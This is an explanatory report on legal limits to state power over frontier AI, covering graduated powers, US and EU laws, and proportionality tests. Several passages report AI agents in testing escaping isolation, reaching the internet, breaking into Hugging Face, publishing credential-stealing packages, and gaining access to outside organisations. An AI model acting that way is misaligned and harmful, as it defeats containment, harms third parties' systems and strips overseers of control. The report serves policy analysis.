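# Graduated powers and fixed limits: how far the state may go in controlling frontier AI training and deployment

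## What does it mean to limit state power over frontier AI by degrees or by fixed lines?

Frontier AI regulation governs the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. State laws on AI in the United States mostly impose duties to report, assess or disclose. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of stopping powers from escalators to AI, found that no American law written for AI lets an official halt a running system. But governments are moving towards such powers. In June 2026 an export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all its users. By early December, three bills before Congress proposed letting a new regulator block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A fourth, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a running model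 after a serious incident. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass it in the lame duck session (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

People disagree about how to limit powers this strong. One view is that officials should weigh the facts of each case and do no more than the danger warrants. Another is that the law should forbid some uses of the power in advance, whatever officials expect to gain from them. Understanding the dispute requires some knowledge of how companies make and release frontier models, because a government can intervene far more easily at some points in that process than at others.

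### From training to release

A developer trains a model by running a program that works through a huge body of text and other data, guesses what comes next, and adjusts numbers called weights so that later guesses improve. California's frontier AI statute, *California SB 53* (2025), in the AGORA archive's text, defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. A model has billions of weights, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy, as Rozenshtein (2026) explained in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Training is expensive but running a trained model is cheap, so Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Frontier AI Regulation* that many more people can afford to misuse a frontier model than to build one.

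Once the weights exist, the developer can keep the model for internal use, so that only its own staff and systems run it. Internal use can matter long before the public sees anything because, as Anderljung and colleagues pointed out, thieves can steal a model before release, and a company may never release a model whose main use is to produce other things for sale. Under a hosted release, outsiders send requests over the internet while the weights stay on the company's servers. The company can then filter requests, drop a customer or withdraw the model. Under an open-weight release, the company publishes the weights for anyone to download, and nobody can reliably recall the copies. After Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model in 2023, users posted them on several websites within a week. An order to the developer can therefore end a hosted release within hours, but it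 is useful against an open-weight release only before publication.

### Why laws count computing power

A law on frontier models has to identify them, preferably before anyone knows what they can do. The usual proxy for capability is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) called it the most suitable measure available because it tracks capability and risk, and regulators can count it. The EU's AI Act includes models above 10²⁵ operations among those with "systemic risk". SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and includes compute used for later fine-tuning. Lieu's bill instead covers systems whose training compute would cost more than $100 million at market prices.

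Fixed compute thresholds go out of date as AI develops. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed one such threshold by the end of 2028, and many of these would probably not be at the frontier. Critics worry more that thresholds will miss models they should cover. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, gives the example of OpenAI's o1-preview. That model probably fell outside an earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed, even though the bill was meant to cover the next generation of frontier models. California now requires a state department to review the state's definitions every year from 2027.

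A compute threshold is a fixed line that determines which developers a law covers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) assigns this role to thresholds in regulation generally. The threshold does not limit what the state may do to a developer once its model crosses the line.

### The ladder of powers

State powers over a developer form a rough ladder, from those that take least to those that take most:

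1. Voluntary review: officials test a model before release if the developer agrees.
2. Reporting: the developer must inform the state about its models, precautions and accidents.
3. Audit: an outside examiner inspects the model or the company.
4. Licence: the developer needs official permission before it trains or releases a model.
5. Restricted access: the state bars some users or some capabilities, and the rest of the service continues.
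6. Suspension: the developer must stop offering or running the model for a time.
7. Shutdown: the developer must stop the model altogether, with no set date for its return.
8. Ban on training: the developer may not make the model in the first place.

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, so it belongs at the bottom of a scale of state power (Mollenkamp, CQ-Roll Call). California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

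An audit and a licence differ in what happens after a bad result. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a framework that requires a federal centre to evaluate frontier models before release but does not let it block them. If the centre misses its deadline, the developer may go ahead anyway. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, one of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compared, would require approval before release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) goes further and proposes that only developers who submit to oversight may train potentially risky frontier systems, which amounts to a ban on training them for every other developer.

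In practice the rungs overlap. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes controls inside AI chips, including a licence that lapses unless an authority renews it. If the chip needs that licence for any use at all, the authority can disable it by not renewing the licence. The bottom rung can also constrain companies more than its name suggests. OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model under protest in June 2026 because the government asked it to, although by Perez's account the government's leverage rested on voluntary agreements.

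### Graded powers and fixed limits

Whether a state's powers over frontier AI are graded and whether the limits on them are fixed are separate questions. Powers are graded if officials can choose among several steps of increasing severity. A limit is fixed if officials may not cross it even when they think the benefits in a particular case are large enough. Without a fixed limit, officials who must move through eight steps in order can still reach the most severe one if they find that the danger calls for it.

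| | Officials weigh each case | The law fixes a limit in advance |
|---|---|---|
| **Several steps** | AI Kill Switch Act: anything from cutting off one account to full shutdown, in proportion to the incident | The same steps, but every order lapses after ten days unless a judge extends it |
| **One step** | The June 2026 order: all foreign access to two models ends at once, under no published standard | A single power to shut a model down, which officials may use only with a judge's warrant |

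The two fixed limits in the table are hypothetical, but the examples of weighing are real. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu presents his bill as a graduated framework in which the government's tools match the severity of the incident, and the text requires an order to be "proportionate". This requirement does restrain officials, and lawyers have developed proportionality into a structured test of whether a measure does more harm than good. But applying it requires judgement, and under this bill the Secretary who wants the order is the first to judge whether it is proportionate.

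Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework published in June 2026, comes closer to the upper right of the table. It pairs a mechanism for blocking dangerous deployments with safeguards against its misuse, and suggests that policymakers begin with a lighter touch. Those safeguards are fixed limits only if an official must follow them even when he thinks the stakes justify ignoring them. Otherwise, they are factors to be weighed against others.

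Declining to grant a power is also different from forbidding it. The June executive order contains a clause that, as Perez quotes it, rules out reading the section on frontier models as authority for mandatory licensing. The clause only kept that section from serving as a source of power, though a developer might have taken it for a fixed limit. About a week later, the government used export controls instead.

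### Triggers and limits

Suppose a statute lets the regulator halt a model once it has caused fifty deaths. This is a bright-line trigger for using state power, though it can look like a bright line limiting that power because lawmakers chose a precise number in advance. By contrast, a statute that forbids regulators from halting a model without a judge's approval does limit their power, and the limit applies however many deaths the model has caused.

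Actual laws contain many numbers of the first sort. SB 53 defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, and it imposes a duty to plan and report but gives no power to halt anything. Lieu's bill sets lower thresholds, at 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage from conduct that nobody intended, and lets the Secretary order a shutdown without a judge's prior approval. The company can ask the Secretary to reconsider and can later go to court, but its request for reconsideration does not pause the order. The bill thus has a bright-line trigger but no bright-line limit that requires a judge to agree first.

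A trigger does restrain officials until the event occurs, provided the law gives them no other power to intervene. After that, it doesn't determine how far they may go, for how long, or over whose objection. For this reason, Perez treats the evidence that justifies a stop separately from the authority to order one. How clear a trigger is also depends on its wording. Ten deaths are easy to count, but the same bill also lists a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, and the company and the government may disagree about whether that has happened.

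Stock exchanges halt trading when prices move past a preset level. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) explains that because people wrote this rule while they were calm, nobody has to make the decision in a panic. The drawback is that a level set too low interrupts harmless activity, while one set too high lets the damage happen first. The argument for deciding while calm applies equally well to limits on state power. A legislature that expects its officials to be frightened one day can decide now what they should not do when that happens.

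### The case for each side

The argument for weighing each case starts from uncertainty. Anderljung and colleagues showed that a model's abilities can jump without warning, sometimes after release, when users find new ways to prompt it or connect it to new tools, and that nobody can test for every task. A legislator who fixes a limit today is therefore deciding how the state may respond to emergencies he cannot foresee. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's own agents, which were being tested and were supposed to be isolated from one another, set up a message board, got onto the internet and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Few drafters would have planned for that. Some harms are also quick and permanent, and Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) noted in *Mapping AI Policy* that a remedy after the fact may come too late for these. A fixed limit that does no harm in ninety-nine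 cases could be ruinous in the hundredth. On this view, it is better to build a competent state and leave it room to act. In *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026) discussed Winter and Bullock's related argument that deep uncertainty is itself a reason for governments to build institutional capacity aggressively. Officials would still have to justify each step with evidence.

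One argument for fixed limits is that officials can misuse discretion. Discretion broad enough for an unforeseen emergency also lets officials act on a grudge, and outsiders can struggle to tell the difference because the government often holds the evidence and may decline to show it. Fear also leads officials to overestimate the benefits of a restriction when accurate judgment matters most, while the losses fall on users and researchers who have no say in the decision. Rozenshtein called the June order a "standardless export letter" that rested on contested facts and personality conflicts, and he reported that the government had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. Rules that apply to everyone make it harder to single out one company, a point that *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* makes about rules built into hardware. Preventive powers also tend to need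 central enforcement, so a state that adopts them to avert catastrophe concentrates power. On this view, a limit that gives way whenever the stakes look high enough would never constrain officials, because they use these powers only when the stakes look high.

Many people support some graduated powers and some fixed limits. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, but he also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The hard part is deciding which protections should survive an emergency, which depends partly on how much delay or harm each could cause in one. Requiring a judge to approve every halt would delay it by an hour if a judge is on call, and perhaps by a week if none is. A rule that the state may never interfere with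 a company's internal research would prevent it from stopping that research, whatever harm resulted.

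## Which powers over frontier AI do governments already hold?

As of December 2026, the European Commission can require a company to take a frontier model off the EU market, and can fine it for refusing. No American official can do this under a law written for AI, although the federal government used export law to similar effect in June. The two systems are more alike in their less severe powers, because both depend heavily on developers to describe their own models and report their own accidents.

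### Review before release

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary review of new models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified process that measures how well a model can hack. The developer of a qualifying model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and may help officials choose those partners. This period can end long before the model's public release.

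The order sets no penalty for developers that decline the review and gives no rights to those that take part. Two closing provisions, both standard in executive orders, further weaken its disclaimer of mandatory licensing. One preserves all agency powers under other laws, including export controls. The other says the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a developer would have to sue under some other law if officials turned the review into a licensing requirement.

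The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests models before release, under separate agreements. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in 2026, joining Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

Critics doubt that the review is voluntary in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the liberal Center for American Progress, relies heavily on OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. On 26 June, two weeks after the export order against Anthropic, OpenAI gave the model only to a small group of partners that it had disclosed to the government. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. These events fit the think tank's view that the action against Anthropic served as a threat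 to everyone else, but they don't establish why OpenAI agreed to the delay. OpenAI also sells to the Defense Department, which gives it other reasons to comply.

A stronger objection is that the rules are secret. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and declined to publish it, so outsiders cannot check whether officials treat companies alike, and a judge reviewing a refusal would have little to assess it against.

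### What developers must report

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but each developer decides what its framework promises. Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026) sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a developer that breaks its own framework or fails to report an incident. Only the state's attorney general can seek the money, and only by suing, so the developer gets a court hearing before it pays. The penalty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still report incidents, but this provision sets no penalty if it doesn't.

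New York's RAISE Act will not take effect until 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually allows 15 days. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) calls this difference critical. The March amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law. The law firm Davis Polk noted that this office can accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's own. The attorney general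 can sue under the act, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that private citizens cannot.

The EU AI Act requires a provider, meaning a company that puts a model on the market, to notify the European Commission once it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models. The provider must also report "serious incidents" without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

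That second duty has a gap, which the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* traced to how lawmakers wrote the Act. They first drafted it for AI systems, meaning complete products with a particular use, and added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared, but they never adapted the definition of a serious incident. That definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. In July, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack that broke into Hugging Face but damaged nothing physical. "Property" in this context appears to mean physical objects, so on a literal reading OpenAI had no duty to report the attack.

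The Commission has tried to close this gap with guidelines that count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary instrument that OpenAI has signed, does the same, but neither document binds a court. OpenAI did report the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. It did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not disclosed whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

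The Act is also difficult to apply to internal models, because it broadly covers models on the EU market. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. The Institute argued that the duty to report arose anyway, because agents running GPT-5.6 Sol joined in and OpenAI released that model on 9 July, while the incident was under way. On that reasoning, the regulator might never learn of an identical attack by internal models alone. The Institute wants officials and courts to read the Act in light of its purpose, which would cover such attacks. But a company that faces a fine for not reporting can fairly expect to know in advance what it must report, so clearer guidelines or an amendment would be better than a broad interpretation after the event.

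California's definition of a reportable incident is narrower still. As the Institute for Law & AI showed, SB 53 requires a developer to report the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if the behaviour shows a material increase in catastrophic risk, which the developer is the first to judge. The report can be a few lines long, and the Office of Emergency Services, which receives it, has no power under SB 53 to require an investigation or a second report. Large developers also send the office quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in internal use of their models, but they choose which assessments to carry out, so a company that investigates less has less to disclose. A California executive order has since directed state agencies to recommend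 a wider definition that would cover the Hugging Face breach.

### Demands for documents and access

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can demand documents from almost any American company, so officials don't have to rely on the company's own account. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, and CBS News reported that it had asked about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. If a company refuses such a demand, the FTC must ask a federal court to enforce it, and the judge can decline. The power is better suited to a case in which a company has misled customers about its safeguards than to one in which it has honestly described a dangerous model.

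*Article 91* of the AI Act allows the European Commission to request the technical documents that a provider must keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance, even if it does not suspect deception. The Commission must give the legal basis and purpose of the request, a deadline, and the fines for a misleading answer. If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model under *Article 92* after consulting a board of representatives from the member states.

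For these evaluations, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials request source code, the weights, the servers that host the model, and the means to inspect and alter the model's state while it runs. They can also request every level of access the provider gives its own staff, and can make the provider turn off logs that would record their tests. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A request must suit the aims of the evaluation, and the provider can object to an outside expert who lacks independence. Neither the article nor the regulation requires a judge to approve the access first, even though the weights may be the most valuable thing the provider owns.

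American states have mostly avoided compulsory inspection. CSIS found that legislators in California and New York considered requiring outside evaluations but removed the requirement from the final text. Illinois, however, approved S.B. 315 in 2026, which requires developers to hire outside auditors.

### Taking a model off the market

*Article 93*, in the European Commission's text, contains the strongest of the EU's powers over general-purpose models. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a provider:

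- comply with its basic duties under the Act;
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk across the EU;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

In EU product law, withdrawal stops a product from reaching new customers, and recall takes it back from those who already have it. The article sets a specific evidential test for ordering a provider to reduce a risk but none for ordering it to withdraw the model, so officials face a vaguer standard for the more severe measure. They must still meet EU law's general requirement of proportionality, but applying that requirement also involves weighing competing considerations.

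The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogues with companies as "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where these dialogues fail. If a provider offers commitments during a formal dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

A company that ignores the European Commission's request to withdraw a model risks a fine. But the Commission cannot shut the model down itself, and a withdrawal affects only the EU market. The company could still run the model in California or use it internally.

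The implementing regulation adds a faster route for emergencies. The Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including one that keeps a model off the market. It must find that the matter is urgent, that there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects, and that the evidence on its face shows a breach of the Act. Interim measures would therefore be unavailable if a model were dangerous but its developer had followed every rule. The regulation does not limit how long the measures can last.

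A provider might also dispute whether the Commission could give itself this power. The Act authorises it to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for cases that may end in a fine, and an order that keeps a product off the market seems to go beyond procedure. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that interim measures only let it do so sooner.

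American officials have had to use powers designed for other fields. Apart from export controls, the clearest example is government purchasing. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its Claude model for domestic mass surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons. In March the department labelled the company a "supply chain risk" under a 2018 statute. It ordered the removal of Anthropic's products from its own systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using Claude in work for the department. Other customers could keep using Claude.

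Anthropic lost its case before the federal appeals court in Washington. The statute covers the risk that someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Two of the three judges read "manipulate" to include limits that a company openly builds into its own product, though they accepted that Anthropic had no bad motive. The Institute for Law & AI argued that Congress had covert tampering in mind, and its evidence from the hearings is strong because the examples lawmakers discussed were Kaspersky, Huawei and ZTE. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. For now, the ruling suggests that courts offer developers limited protection when a statute is loosely worded and the subject is national security.

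Prosecutors might use the federal anti-hacking law when an AI agent breaks into someone else's computers. The Institute considers this arguable, but courts would first have to decide whose intent counts when no person chose the target.

### Fines, hearings and judges

A company that breaks the EU's rules on general-purpose models, intentionally or through negligence, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Article 101*, in the European Commission's text, applies the same ceiling to a company that gives misleading answers, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a request to withdraw a model. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the ceiling is $1.5 billion, while California can seek at most $1 million per violation.

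In return, *Article 94*, in Mishcon de Reya's online edition of the Act, gives providers the procedural rights in a product safety regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019). Officials must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to challenge it. They must also give the company at least ten working days to make its case before they act, unless the matter is too urgent. If they act without hearing the company, they must hear it as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure.

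Companies that face a fine have firmer protection. The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, and provide the documents behind the findings on request. It generally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each new investigative step restarts the five years, but the total cannot exceed ten years, excluding time spent in court. None of these rules has an exception for urgency.

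EU law sets a fixed limit on the Commission's power to fine a company and a flexible one on its power to order a model off the market. There is a good reason for this, since a fine can wait three weeks, while removing a dangerous model may be too urgent to delay that long. But a company may never recover the customers it loses during a mistaken withdrawal, whereas a mistaken fine can be repaid with interest.

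The Court of Justice of the European Union can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act, according to *Recital 169*, in Mishcon de Reya's edition. It has the most freedom over fines, which it can cancel, reduce or increase. For other decisions, it checks whether the Commission acted lawfully. Under the EU treaties, a challenge does not automatically suspend a decision, but the Court can order a suspension.

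### The first enforcement cases

The Commission has held these powers since 2 August 2026 and used them that October, after the summer's hacking incidents. It sent information requests to OpenAI, over the Hugging Face attack, and to Anthropic, one of whose models had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

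The Commission says it has only requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic and is assessing their replies. It has not publicly moved to restrict either company's models. Formal investigations may follow in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report that Stanciuc (2026) summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

The main legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for research. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Legal experts doubt that the Act covers them, because both happened during tests. If they are right, the EU has much weaker powers over experimental models that have not yet passed their developers' own checks than over models that companies have already judged fit to sell.

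### The missing rungs

| Step | American laws and orders on AI | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review | June executive order; testing agreements | Technical dialogues |
| Reporting | SB 53; RAISE Act from January 2027 | Incident reports; information requests |
| Audit | Illinois S.B. 315 | Evaluations by the AI Office |
| Licence | None | None |
| Restricted access | None | Restriction on the EU market |
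| Suspension | None | Interim measures, if a breach appears likely |
| Shutdown | None | Withdrawal or recall in the EU only |
| Ban on training | None | None |

The American column lists no power stronger than the audit, partly because legislators chose not to grant one. S.B. 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York kept this requirement, and that those that became law mostly resembled existing industry practice.

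Those gaps may protect less against abuse of state power than they seem to. In 2026 the federal government still intervened against Anthropic and influenced the release of GPT-5.6, using an export rule, a purchasing statute and a private request. Congress wrote none of these for that purpose, so none came with the notice, hearing or published standard that a law on frontier models could have required.

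The gap also leaves officials with poor options when a problem is real but limited. Suppose a developer reports that its model has begun helping users break into hospital networks. No American law on AI lets an official order the company to disable that capability for a week while engineers fix the model. The official can ask the company to do so voluntarily, or look for an export rule that would cut off every foreign user.

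## How is a coercive power justified case by case?

If people are using a developer's model to break into hospital networks, an official who may use any of the graduated powers against the developer must still decide which one the facts justify. Courts in Germany, Canada, Israel and South Africa judge such decisions with the proportionality test, which sets four conditions for restricting a right. American courts use a different method with many of the same parts, and scholars of public health and regulation have developed their own frameworks for choosing among powers.

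### The proportionality test

Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, is one of the test's leading theorists. Barak (2012), in *The nature and function of proportionality*, separates the scope of a right from the protection it receives. A company's freedom to do business may cover the release of a model, for example, but the state can restrict that freedom if the restriction meets all four conditions:

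- **Proper purpose:** the measure serves an aim important enough to justify limiting a right.
- **Rational connection:** the measure can advance that aim.
- **Necessity:** no measure that restricts the right less would advance the aim equally well.
- **Balance:** the benefit is in proportion to the harm to the right.

Canada's version comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *R. v. Oakes* (1986). A drug statute presumed that anyone who possessed a narcotic meant to sell it, and required the accused to prove otherwise. The court accepted that curbing the drug trade was important enough to limit a right, but it struck down the presumption because possessing a small amount does not rationally show an intention to sell. It also held that whoever wants to limit a right, usually the government, must prove that the limit is justified.

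Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1*, a guide to the case law, describes how judges apply each condition. They distrust abstract aims, so "stopping this model from helping people attack hospitals" would be a stronger justification than "national security". Rational connection is easy to show, since the government need only show that it is reasonable to suppose the measure may help. Necessity is harder to show, because the government should bring evidence of why it did not choose a milder measure. The restriction must also have a basis in law that is clear and accessible enough for people to follow. A secret binding policy on model releases would fail this requirement before a judge considered the other conditions.

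Barak's *Necessity* (2012) gives the example of German food regulations that banned certain sweets made mostly of rice but containing cocoa powder, so that shoppers would not buy them by mistake. The Constitutional Court struck down the ban because a warning label would have protected shoppers just as well. In the hospital case, a suspension would be unnecessary if the developer could block hacking requests just as reliably while keeping the rest of the service running. If its filter would miss one hacking request in twenty, the government could argue that the milder measure is less effective.

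A measure can be necessary and still fail the final condition. Barak (2012), in *Proportionality stricto sensu (balancing)*, describes a case about the route of Israel's security fence in the West Bank. The court accepted that any less harmful measure would provide less security, but it rejected the route because cutting residents off from their farmland would harm them out of proportion to the security gained. The state therefore had to accept somewhat less security.

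Barak calls this final condition a line that the legislature cannot cross, but the line moves with the facts because judges find it by weighing benefits against harms. Repeated weighing can still produce firmer rules. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Proportionality in Public Policy* describes an effort to extract "red lines" from the European Court of Human Rights' fair-trial decisions.

### American levels of scrutiny

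American courts first put a case into a category and then apply that category's standard. They apply strict scrutiny to, among other things, laws that restrict speech because of its content, and intermediate scrutiny to many laws that restrict speech for reasons unrelated to its content.

| | Proportionality | Strict scrutiny | Intermediate scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aim** | Important enough to limit a right | Compelling | Important |
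| **Link to the aim** | Rational connection | Narrow tailoring | Substantial relation |
| **Milder measures** | The state must use one if it works equally well | The state must usually use the least restrictive effective one | The state need not use the mildest, but may not restrict speech much more than it needs to |
| **Final balance** | A separate condition | No separate condition | No separate condition |

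Most business regulation faces a weaker standard called rational basis review, under which a law survives if it has any conceivable rational link to a legitimate aim. The choice of standard therefore often decides the case, though some laws survive even strict scrutiny. Adam Winkler, an American law professor, found in 2006 that federal courts had upheld about 30% of the laws they reviewed under strict scrutiny between 1990 and 2003.

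The American method settles part of the weighing in advance, so a developer that knows its category can roughly predict what the government must prove, which it may not learn until the judgment under an open-ended balancing test. But the categories depend mainly on the kind of right and the kind of law, so a one-day suspension and a permanent shutdown could fall under the same standard. Judges would have to account for the difference when they examined how narrowly the government had tailored its order. Proportionality suits graduated powers better in this respect, because it requires stronger justification for more severe measures.

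### Choosing a rung or climbing to it

*Public health*, a 2007 report by the British Nuffield Council on Bioethics, contains a well-known "intervention ladder". The lowest rung is doing nothing or only monitoring. The next rungs are informing people, enabling choices, changing defaults, offering incentives, imposing disincentives and restricting choice. The highest is eliminating choice, as when the state isolates patients with an infectious disease. Higher rungs need stronger justification, but doing nothing needs justification too, since a government that sets no speed limit may allow deaths it could have prevented.

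The Nuffield ladder is a tool for comparing options before anyone acts. An official who faces a dangerous epidemic can go straight to compulsory isolation if the milder options would plainly fail.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) describes an enforcement pyramid. The regulator starts at the wide base with persuasion. If the company does not cooperate, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then to civil and criminal penalties, and finally to suspending or revoking the company's licence. When the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down. In theory, most cases end near the base because companies know that the regulator can reach the top.

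Dawson (2016) points out in *Snakes and Ladders* that public health ethics uses the phrase "least restrictive alternative" for two different ideas. Larry Gostin, a health lawyer, uses it to mean that officials should pick the least intrusive measure that can best achieve their goal. For the physician and ethicist Ross Upshur, it means that officials should use more coercive methods only after less coercive ones have failed. Barak's necessity condition does not require the state to try each milder measure first. His account sounds like Upshur's because the legislature starts with the mildest option and slowly moves on to stricter ones, but it does this in its deliberations, before it restricts anyone.

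The ladder and the pyramid often recommend the same thing, but they differ when the failure of the first step could itself be the disaster. Suppose a warning to the developer costs nothing and has a 10% chance of failing, while a suspension costs $100 million and always works. If a failed warning leads to $20 million in damage before the regulator can suspend the model, warning first has an expected cost of 10% of $120 million, or $12 million, which is far less than the cost of suspending at once. If the damage is instead $10 billion, the expected cost of warning first rises to $1.01 billion, about ten times the cost of an immediate suspension. With these figures, the two strategies cost the same when the damage is $900 million.

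An official using the Nuffield ladder would compare these outcomes and go straight to suspension in the $10 billion case. An official who followed the pyramid mechanically would send a warning, which is not what Braithwaite intended. In later work he treated starting at the base as a presumption that regulators should override for compelling reasons, and gave the example of a gunman who has killed one hostage and is threatening to kill another.

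The pyramid can also work for serious dangers if the regulator learns of a failure before the harm occurs. When attackers have barely begun to exploit a known flaw, for example, the regulator could give the developer 24 hours to install a filter and suspend the model if the filter isn't in place by then. This would have done little about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, because nobody knew of a problem to warn the company about until the agents had acted.

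Starting with a severe measure deprives regulators of evidence, a loss that the arithmetic leaves out. An official who suspends a model because of a prediction never finds out whether a warning would have worked, so the next official has no better evidence. A regulator that tries milder measures when failure would be tolerable learns which companies respond to them.

The order of the rungs is also less obvious than it seems. Dawson noted that Nuffield places a cycle lane above the provision of information, although the lane takes away nobody's freedom. *A balanced intervention ladder* (2015) objects that the Nuffield ladder treats every intervention as a cost to autonomy, when some interventions increase it. Powers over AI raise similar problems. Suspension normally ranks above restricted access, but a foreign hospital would probably rather lose a model for a week, along with everyone else,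 than lose it permanently under a rule against foreign users. An official who compares only the names of the rungs will miss how long a measure lasts and how many people it affects.

### Alexy's weight formula

Robert Alexy, a German legal philosopher, tried to show how judges can strike the final balance rationally. Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, grades the interference with a right as light, moderate or serious, and uses the same scale for the harm that would follow if the state did not interfere. In one example, Germany's Constitutional Court considered a duty to print health warnings on tobacco products. The duty interfered only lightly with producers' freedom and addressed a serious danger, so the court called the result obvious. A total ban on tobacco would have been a serious interference.

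Alexy expressed the comparison as a formula:

W(i,j) = (Iᵢ × Wᵢ × Rᵢ) ÷ (Iⱼ × Wⱼ × Rⱼ)

The top line concerns the right and the bottom line the competing aim, here public safety. I is the seriousness of the interference with the right, or of the harm to safety if the state does not interfere, and is scored 1 for light, 2 for moderate or 4 for serious. W is the abstract weight of each principle, meaning its importance apart from the case, and it cancels out when the two weights are equal. R is the reliability of the factual claims on each side, scored 1 for reliable, ½ for plausible or ¼ for not evidently false.

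The right prevails if the result is above 1, and the measure stands if it is below 1. Alexy treats a result of exactly 1, a tie, as a case of discretion. He illustrated this with a decision that upheld Germany's ban on cannabis, although the court found the evidence for the ban only plausible. Even if the harm to public health was serious (4), evidence that was only plausible (½) meant the denominator was no more than 4 × ½ = 2. A moderate interference with liberty would then give a tie, so the ban could survive only if the interference was no more than moderate.

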